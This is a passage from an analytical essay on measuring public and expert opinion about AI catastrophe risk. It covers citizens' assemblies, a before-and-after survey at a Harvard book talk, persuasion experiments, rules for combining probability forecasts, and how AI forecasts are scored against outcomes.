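The Swiss assembly took 160 days of its members' time, not counting the work of organisers and facilitators. Digital tools don't necessarily make deliberation cheap. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial with two English councils. In Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered an online question about social care, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the population, discussed it over three sessions. The budget covers several phases and both councils, so it isn't the cost of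 one assembly. A global assembly would also have to pay for translation, and for travel or technology.

Events can overtake deliberation. When Stanford's participants discussed Colorado's law in October 2025, it had not yet come into force. Government Technology reports that legislators delayed enforcement until 30 June 2026, and CAID, which tracks state AI laws, describes a later proposal by a governor's working group to replace the law. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* acknowledges that companies are already deploying agents, and so in effect making decisions, while the debate about the agents' autonomy continues.

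A standing assembly would save the months spent recruiting and training a new group for every question. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent one for the United Kingdom. Its members would gain experience, but they would become less like the public they represent, and companies would have longer to lobby them. Fixed terms limit both effects. Setting thresholds in advance, as Xiyue suggests for emergencies, is probably the better way to keep up with AI, since officials can then apply them to systems that didn't exist when the assembly met.

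Weak influence is harder to fix. OpenAI had agreed to consider and answer the Collective Intelligence Project's report, which is more than EPFL's members were promised. The company replied that overreliance on AI needs more thorough evaluation, listed work already under way and said it supported research in line with the recommendations, but it didn't commit to any particular change.

Supporters prefer to cite the French climate convention. According to the essay *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, its 150 members met for seven long weekends and wrote 149 proposals, of which more than 60% are now in policy. That figure depends heavily on whether weakened versions of proposals count. The convention also worked out how to meet an existing emissions target, whereas governments have no agreed target for the risk from AI.

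In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens power over government contracts. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules an AI model should follow. To win federal contracts, companies would have to train a model on one of these. That would give citizens real influence without a ban. But experts in government and industry would compile the training material, and AI companies could submit their own constitutions, so the choice of briefing would matter even more than in Switzerland. The council would also decide only how models should behave, and companies could still build more powerful ones at any pace.

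## Measuring whether an event changed minds

An organiser can count how many people changed their answers during a talk by asking the same question before and after it. To learn why they changed, the organiser also needs a comparison group, as in Stanford's deliberative polls. It is harder still to tell whether people now judge the risk better. A public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026 used only a before-and-after survey, and its organisers reported the results in unusual detail.

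### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his arguments and raising objections. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

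Kestin and Soares published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. For their main question, they used ESPAI's question about human extinction or disempowerment and added the condition that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose from seven bins: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

Of the people who came, 129 answered before the event and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 of them. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin. The mean, calculated by treating each answer as the midpoint of its bin, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher bin, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same bin.

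The paper's conclusion reports that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only about six points. The mean gives a better idea of how far the audience moved, because with bins this wide, one person going from 59% to 61% can raise the median by 20 points.

Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had heard about the arguments before that day.

| Prior familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Mean shift (points) |
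|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining respondent, who had heard nothing before the event, raised their estimate. Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with people's estimates. Afterwards, less familiar people gave higher estimates, plausibly because they were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the self-described experts may have been better able to engage with Kestin's objections, but only two of the ten changed their estimates, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. They also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had heard nothing new may have rated their earlier knowledge more highly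 and people who were startled may have underrated theirs.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%. On average, confidence increased most among those who had known little beforehand. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares read as a sign of belief updating. But a one-sided case can also make people more confident, whether or not it is right.

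### Where 3,734 to 1 comes from

Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for the upward shift. This means the data are 3,734 times more probable if people who change their answer have a 29/35 chance of moving up, which is the proportion in the data, than if they are equally likely to move up or down. The calculation leaves out the 54 people who didn't change.

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

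If both directions were equally likely, the chance of exactly 29 upward moves out of 35 would be about 1 in 21,000. If the true rate of upward moves were 29/35, that chance would be about 17.6%, which is 3,734 times as high.

This method unfairly favours the second hypothesis by choosing it after seeing the data. Nobody predicted a rate of 29/35, and no other rate would fit the data better. A fairer comparison treats every upward rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible beforehand and averages over them. Every count from 0 to 35 upward moves is then equally likely, so the chance of 29 is 1 in 36. Dividing this by the 1 in 21,000 chance under the first hypothesis gives about 588:1.

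That is still strong evidence that people tended to move up, but averaging matters more in small groups. Nine of the people with a little familiarity moved, all up, so the reported ratio for them is 2⁹, or 512:1. Averaging reduces it to about 51:1. Two of the experts moved, both down, so their reported ratio is 4:1. Averaging reduces it to 1.3:1, which is almost no evidence.

Neither 3,734:1 nor 588:1 shows that the new estimates are more accurate. If a sceptic had given the talk and 29 people had moved down and six up, the same calculations would have given the same ratios in favour of a downward shift. The ratios also can't show why people changed their estimates, since they would be the same whether people were responding to a good argument or trying to please the speaker.

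### Other reasons for the shift

The audience chose to come to a talk with an alarming title. Before it began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Their median answer was also far above the 5% that AI researchers gave on ESPAI's version of the question. Self-selection explains the high starting point better than it explains the change in views, but people who choose such a talk may also be more open to its argument. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same talk would affect a random group of adults.

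Soares argued one side without an opponent. Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer each one, and a committed sceptic would have pressed harder. Soares also co-wrote the study, although anyone can check its main calculation using the published counts.

People who have just listened to an author for an hour may feel pressure to report more concern. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymous polling reduces but does not eliminate that pressure.

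Dropouts are a less serious problem for the direction of the shift. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk annoyed them. But in the matched group, 23 more people moved up than down, so to cancel the shift, at least 23 more of the 40 dropouts would have had to move down than up. The size of the shift is less certain, because about half the audience is missing from the matched results.

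The bins hide some changes and exaggerate others. A person who goes from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged, while one who goes from 59% to 61% counts as moving 20 points. These errors can go in either direction, so they can't easily explain why there were 29 moves up and only six down.

With no control group, nobody knows how similar people would have answered after an hour without the talk. News is unlikely to have changed people's answers in so short a time, but being asked twice could have.

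### When both sides speak

On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing towards the sceptics.

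The debate was balanced, but the vote on it was unreliable. Karl von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that the voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the audience voted later by email. He first reported that support fell from 67% to 61%, but a reader pointed out that the organisers had published a final figure of 64%. The number of people who answered the email is unknown, and a difference in who voted could easily explain a three-point fall.

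A notice on the Munk Debates website said that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing, which doesn't show how many people changed their minds. If 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes, support would still have fallen by three points, although 37% had changed their minds. Kestin and Soares avoided this mistake by matching each person's two answers.

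### Testing arguments and headlines

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll in which AI Impacts asked participants for the probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI before and after they each read one of eleven arguments. In the main round, with 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise for the ten real arguments was about 1.3 points. The write-up doesn't say whether participants received their arguments at random.

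With 100 people moving up and 75 down, the two kinds of likelihood ratio favour different conclusions. The ratio for the best-fitting rate against an even split is 6:1. Averaging over all rates instead gives about 0.56:1, which slightly favours an even split.

The eleventh argument, a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So an audience's praise for a talk is poor evidence that it changed their minds, let alone that its arguments were sound.

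An earlier round listed counterarguments under each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments were responsible, because estimates rose overall in the rounds without them. If so, the choice of which objections to present may determine whether an audience's estimates rise or fall.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. The argument was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to extinction, and a reader suggested that this pulled people towards 5%. That seems likely, since the median participant had started at 11%. Quoting a figure to alarm an audience may reassure people who had a higher one in mind.

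The strongest experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines on existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

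Because the comparison was with a control group, the headlines probably caused the rise. But the rise was small, and on a 1-to-10 scale it was weaker and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. A person can decide that AI could kill everyone without thinking it any more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that the wording might mix up different judgements and asked about likelihood separately in later experiments.

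The headline study also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and found no consistent evidence that it does. Participants still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks, found a larger effect with a weaker design. In 2023 it showed 500 Americans and Dutch people a video or an article on AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to its *Paper Summary*. The Observatory had no control group and didn't check whether the effect lasted. It counted someone's awareness as increased if their estimate rose, and recorded "no effect" if the estimate fell or stayed the same. An article that raised 40% of estimates and lowered another 40% would therefore be recorded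 as increasing awareness in 40% of people and reducing it in none.

### A design that would separate the explanations

An organiser who expects 300 people could ask them at registration for their estimates and how familiar they are with the arguments, then randomly assign them to three halls. One group would hear Soares, another a sceptic, and the third a talk on something unrelated, such as astronomy. Everyone would answer the same estimate questions again at home, on a form sent by someone other than the speakers. They would type each estimate as a percentage instead of choosing a range.

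Suppose the average estimate starts at 50% in every hall and ends at 57% after Soares, 45% after the sceptic and 51% after the astronomer. If these differences are larger than chance would produce, Soares raised estimates by six points and the sceptic lowered them by six, because estimates would have risen by one point anyway. The organiser should ask again after three months. If a six-point rise has shrunk to one by then, it was mostly a reaction to the evening. The organiser should record people who don't answer the later surveys as missing and count them separately for each hall, in case one speaker led more people to stop responding.

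Researchers already use each part of this design on other subjects. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, in which a planned 1,500 participants would each watch one of three videos: one on how technology can replace workers, one on how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated one on economic theory. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the control group talked to an AI system about a neutral topic, so the two groups' conversations differed only in content. *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, a registered trial on beliefs about climate change, includes a follow-up survey.

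Random assignment would not remove self-selection, because everyone in the three halls would still have signed up for an event on AI risk. To learn about the general public, the organiser would have to invite a random sample and pay people to come.

### Persuasion and better judgement

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only persuasion, not accuracy. If Soares raises people's estimates and the sceptic lowers them by as much, at least one of the two has made his audience less accurate, and the experiment can't show which.

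Researchers have an easier task with beliefs they can check. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined why conversations with an AI system reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers stopped telling the system to persuade but let it present facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, not detectably less than with the standard version. Removing the facts made the effect about seven points smaller. Because the conspiracy theories were poorly supported, a fall in belief was an improvement.

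Nobody knows whether 50% or 57% is the more accurate estimate about AI, but an organiser could use the same method. Some people would hear the talk with its evidence, and others would hear a version with the same confidence and stories but no evidence. If both versions changed people's estimates equally, the evidence probably wasn't what persuaded them.

Campaigners may not need to know whether an event changed minds. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which would mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. These results are useful for planning a campaign, but a message that fails to mobilise people can still be true.

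A changed estimate may not lead to action either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments in which AI systems changed people's attitudes and also got them to sign petitions or give money. It found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. An organiser who wants to know whether a talk will lead people to act should therefore measure that directly, for example by offering a real petition afterwards.

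Some signs of better judgement don't depend on knowing the true risk. After a good discussion, people should be able to state the best argument against their own view, and their estimates should respond to conditions that matter. Kestin and Soares could have asked half the audience to assume that governments intervene early and the other half to assume that the companies continue unimpeded. If the newcomers had given the same answer under both assumptions, they would probably have learned how worried Soares is but not what he thinks the danger depends on.

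## Combining the answers and reporting the spread

Organisers usually want to combine the answers into one figure. Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The group's estimate is 5%, 6.1% or 23.2%, depending on which rule the organiser uses.

### Three rules

The median is the middle answer once the organiser has sorted them, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number:

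(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = (0.1% + 1% + 5% + 20% + 90%) ÷ 5 = 23.2%

The third rule, the geometric mean of odds, starts by turning each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). A 20% chance becomes odds of 0.25 (1 to 4), and a 90% chance becomes 9 (9 to 1). The organiser multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = O ÷ (1 + O)

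The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 9. The fifth root of their product is 0.0654, and 0.0654 ÷ 1.0654 gives a probability of 6.1%.

Taking the geometric mean of odds, rather than of probabilities, ensures that the combined chances of an event happening and not happening sum to 100%. In an example from *aggregating forecasts*, a LessWrong discussion, Alice gives rain an 80% chance and Bob gives it 99%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain and a 4.8% chance of a dry day. The geometric mean of their probabilities would give 89% for rain and 4.5% for a dry day, which sum to only 93.5%.

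Changing one of the five experts' answers shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 5% | 23.2% | 6.1% |
| Highest answer rises from 90% to 99% | 5% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 5% | 23.2% | 2.5% |

The expert at 90% supplies 18 of the mean's 23.2 points. The geometric mean depends much less on his answer, but it more than halves if the most sceptical expert writes 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Few people can reliably distinguish between those probabilities when thinking about the year 2100. If she writes 0%, the geometric mean becomes 0% whatever the others write. By one reader's count, seven participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did give extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero.

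### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right rule for someone who believes that one of the experts is correct and has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who put the probability of an event at 1% and 10%. Someone who trusts them equally should pay up to £5.50 for a bet that returns £100 if the event happens, because the mean is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

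A critic of the geometric mean gave a starker example on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two surveyors inspect a holiday flat. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing each night, and the other says 1 in 10 trillion. Nobody should sleep there, but the geometric mean of the odds puts the danger at about 1 in 3 million a night, which sounds safe enough.

The geometric mean suits a different situation, in which every expert is about equally good and each answer is a piece of evidence. Its main theoretical attraction is that it handles news consistently. Suppose all five experts learn something that doubles their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean then rises from 6.1% to 11.6%, whether the organiser combines the answers before or after the news. With the mean, the order matters: updating each expert and then averaging gives 28%, while averaging first and then updating gives 38%. (The median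 passes this test too.)

Some evidence also suggests that the geometric mean gives more accurate forecasts. A review on the same forum cites two large evaluations in which it beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and an older study in which it did about as well as the arithmetic mean. But such tests need questions with known outcomes, so they can't show how well the geometric mean works for forecasts of human extinction.

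Reporting the median makes the weakest claim, because the median is only the middle answer and isn't affected by how extreme the others are. It describes opinion well but is a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention, since it would stay at 5% even if the two highest answers were both 99%.

No rule for combining answers helps much when a group has split into two camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, 11 concerned participants had a median of 20% and 11 sceptics a median of 0.12%. If everyone had held their own side's median, the mean would have been 10% and the geometric mean of odds 1.7%, and no participant would have believed either figure. The overall median would then have been 0.12% with one extra sceptic, or 20% with one extra concerned participant. Anyone reporting on such a group should give a separate figure for each camp and the number of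 people in it.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity, offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at about 15%, assuming someone builds AGI, and said that a figure below 3% would greatly change its plans. A health economist's entry, "Dissolving AI Risk", estimated the chance at 1.6%.

The economist started from a model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires several steps to happen in turn. For example, it must be hard to build AI that pursues the goals people intend, and a misbehaving system must be able to gain enough power to overcome humanity. Forty-two readers of three online forums estimated the probability of each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average estimates for the six steps gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe.

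The economist objected that this calculation ignores how unsure people are about each step, and that the uncertainty does not cancel out. A low answer for one step can lower the total more than a high answer can raise it. If all six steps have a 60% chance, the total is 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, but raising one to 100% only increases it to 7.8%.

To measure the effect, the economist built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. About half the forecasts came out below 3%, and a few were above 50%. The economist concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a small chance that it is very dangerous, and summarised the forecasts by their geometric mean of odds, 1.6%.

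The method came from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but it wouldn't be surprising to find none, since the chance of that would be 50%.

Several readers replied that the analogy fails when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If a coin toss determines whether we face a 1% or a 99% risk, our risk is 50%, the ordinary mean. The essay's own results include a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. That possibility alone contributes at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the total risk, so the total can't be 1.6%. The mean of the 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%.

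If the forecasts describe worlds we might live in, this objection is decisive against the headline figure. The economist could instead treat them as the opinions of 5,000 experts, for whom a geometric mean is defensible, but these experts don't exist. Suppose one respondent gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%. Their overall forecasts are 1 in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random produces forecasts with a mean of only 2.6%, because most mixtures contain several of the first respondent's low answers. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others, and mixing destroys that pattern.

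When readers raised this, the economist also multiplied each real respondent's own six answers. The results are approximate, because some people skipped questions.

| | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The same 42 people's answers can therefore produce a risk of 1.6% or 17.3%. Most of the difference comes from the choice between the mean and the geometric mean. A few low answers also had a large effect. When the economist removed the lowest tenth of answers at each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Almost every respondent gave a risk above 1.6% when asked directly, so that figure poorly summarizes what the group thought.

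In the discussion, the economist admitted having no principled reason to prefer one kind of mean here, and said that the spread mattered more than any single figure. One example was a house in an area where a bad electrician once worked. A house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and any other has a 1% chance. An owner who knows only the average will buy expensive insurance, whereas an owner who knows about the electrician will first find out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to look at the spread, but only if the spread reflects facts about the houses. The survey recorded differences between people, which may have little to do with how dangerous the possible worlds are.

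### One person's uncertainty and a group's disagreement

Two respondents can both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% and mean different things. One thinks survival will come down to luck, and that no research could reveal the outcome in advance. The other thinks controlling AI is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99% risk, and that a few years of research may show which. To tell these views apart, the organiser has to ask what each respondent could learn that would change their answer, and by how much.

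Readers of timeline forecasts often mistake agreement between forecasters for certainty about the date. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Both defined AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who saw only these two dates might think the project expected AGI between 2030 and 2035 with some confidence.

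Their full forecasts were far wider. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published two days before the new year, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate an AGI developer's coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. That range spans almost 58 years, and he expects AGI to come after this milestone. Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

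An organiser who has each person's full distribution can measure the two kinds of spread separately. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, splits neatly:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose two researchers have mean dates of 2033 and 2037, each with a standard deviation of 15 years. The individual variances average 225 and the variance of the two means is 4, so disagreement between the researchers makes up less than 2% of the total variance of 229. A chart of the two mean dates would show only this disagreement and leave out each researcher's own uncertainty. The formula works only with dates, so the organiser has to report any probability of "never" separately.

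The narrow range of median dates at the Summit on Existential Security likewise describes only how much the attendees differed from one another.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts should make each person's own forecast wider. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally informed people, many with insights from other fields, are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. This is sensible advice for someone forming a view, but it complicates the organiser's work. If an expert has already widened her forecast to allow for her colleagues' views, combining it with theirs counts some of the disagreement twice.

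Even one person's forecast can yield several "predicted dates". The AI Futures Project distinguishes the most likely year, the median, and the date its computer model produces when every input is set to its median. The most likely year usually comes before the median because timelines have a long tail of late dates. For the economist with 20 chips, the most likely years were 2031–35 and the median was about 2038.

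Newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent compared the project's most likely year as of April 2025 with the new model's output for median inputs. They also presented the default output on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a smaller delay than readers would have gathered from the coverage.

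### Charts of p(doom)

Charts that compare famous people's p(doom) have the same weakness, and it is easier to see. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book on AI and extinction, puts everyone on one scale from 0 to 100% for "catastrophic or extinction-level outcomes". It groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, and marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced systems. According to a note, definitions, periods and conditions vary, and readers should compare the figures with caution. But a shared scale is meant for comparison, and few people read the note before they look at the dots.

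A researcher might give extinction 2%, any AI takeover (including one that ends in extinction) 10%, and very bad outcomes of every kind 30%. She could appear at any of these three values on such a chart, depending on which question an interviewer asked, so two people who agree completely could appear 28 points apart.

Globaia's *How It Could Go* handles this better, with a p(doom) chart that uses a different marker shape for each of four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. The chart plots only figures that people have stated themselves. Those who have never given a number appear in a separate band with their words, so nobody has to guess what percentage "deeply worried" means. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that its author has revised, and readers can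 look up the wording, date and source of each estimate.

All four shapes still share an axis, and from a distance they look like one cloud. Four separate panels would be safer. Even then, a median of the dots would have no clear meaning, because the dots would not be a sample of anything.

Globaia also compares the estimates with the risks that regulators accept from other technologies, which are mostly yearly. It converts a probability P of disaster by 2100 into a yearly risk p with the formula

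1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

Spread evenly over 75 years, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. The yearly limit for a single existing dam is 1 in 10,000. Globaia rightly leaves out the 10% from the latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI, because that question had no deadline. But hardly anyone believes the risk is the same every year. LEAP's median forecasts for slow progress imply that the yearly risk of catastrophe is more than twice as high between 2030 and 2050 as in the following half-century. The yearly figures give a sense of scale, but they aren't estimates of how much danger anyone expects next year.

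### What to publish

Changes between rounds are especially hard to interpret, because a new figure can reflect new evidence, new respondents or a new method. The AI Futures Project explains its changes well. It attributed the later dates in its December 2025 model more to better modelling than to developments in AI. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

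AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. METR had released a new version of its measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, and three new models had continued the fast recent trend. Both men therefore shortened their estimates of the doubling time for task length, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for when AI could automate coding, from reliably handling tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. A reader who accepts the measurements but doubts the lower threshold can see which part of the change to discount.

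Anyone who publishes a survey or workshop on AGI or AI catastrophe should include the following.

- The exact wording of each question, with its definitions, deadline, conditions and answer format, and any examples that respondents saw.
- How the organiser chose the sample, and how the people who answered compare with the group they are meant to represent.
- The response rate, as numbers of people invited, people who answered each question and people who dropped out.
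- The raw distribution, ideally every answer without names, so that readers can apply a different rule. If the organiser changed answers of 0% or 100% to make a formula work, the report should say so.
- The quartiles next to every median, with a label that says whether they describe differences between people or one person's uncertainty.
- The funding, and whether the funder had a hand in the questions or the choice of participants. Readers can allow for Open Philanthropy's part in the adversarial collaboration only because the institute disclosed it.
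- Changes since the previous round in the wording, the sample and the method of combining answers, along with the results for people who answered both times.

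## Checking forecasts against events

A forecaster who gives each of several events a 70% chance expects three in ten of them not to happen, so a single miss doesn't show that she was wrong. Organisers therefore score many of her forecasts and take the average. They usually use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

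In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the XPT, had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%. Those forecasts score

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

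Both scores are very poor, though the experts' is slightly better. If the AI systems had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored better, with 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007. Squaring the difference also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.30 if she says it is certain.

The formula is little use for comparing forecasts of extinction. The tournament's median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. If it happens, nobody will be alive to calculate the scores. If it doesn't, the experts will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters 0.00001, which are both nearly perfect. Survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1, because they gave it a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%, and researchers would have to wait until 2100 for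 even that evidence. They therefore turn to forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and ask whether the people who did well on those agree about the long run.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI milestones, and both groups had thought the actual outcomes unlikely.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
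|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% probability and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap in accuracy between the tournament's best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

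The climate questions may help explain this. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. In both fields the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, so this pattern may be a coincidence.

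Individual forecasters did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to compete with the no-change rule but not clearly with the trend. Printing the trend next to any published short-range forecast would therefore help readers see whether the experts improve on it.

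The institute also sorted participants by accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast well were about as worried about 2100 as people who had forecast badly.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because 38 questions on subjects from bioweapons to solar power give a noisy measure of how well someone understands AI. Noise pushes a correlation towards zero even when the relationship is real. The finding does rule out the strong, obvious link that both sides had hoped for.

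### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked more of its questions about AI itself. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
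|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
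| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from Cybench. They were also a little easier to make than the table suggests. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after launch, so some people had a much better starting point than others. The results are also slightly uncertain, because the RE-Bench figure comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld figure from 66.3% after publishing its review.

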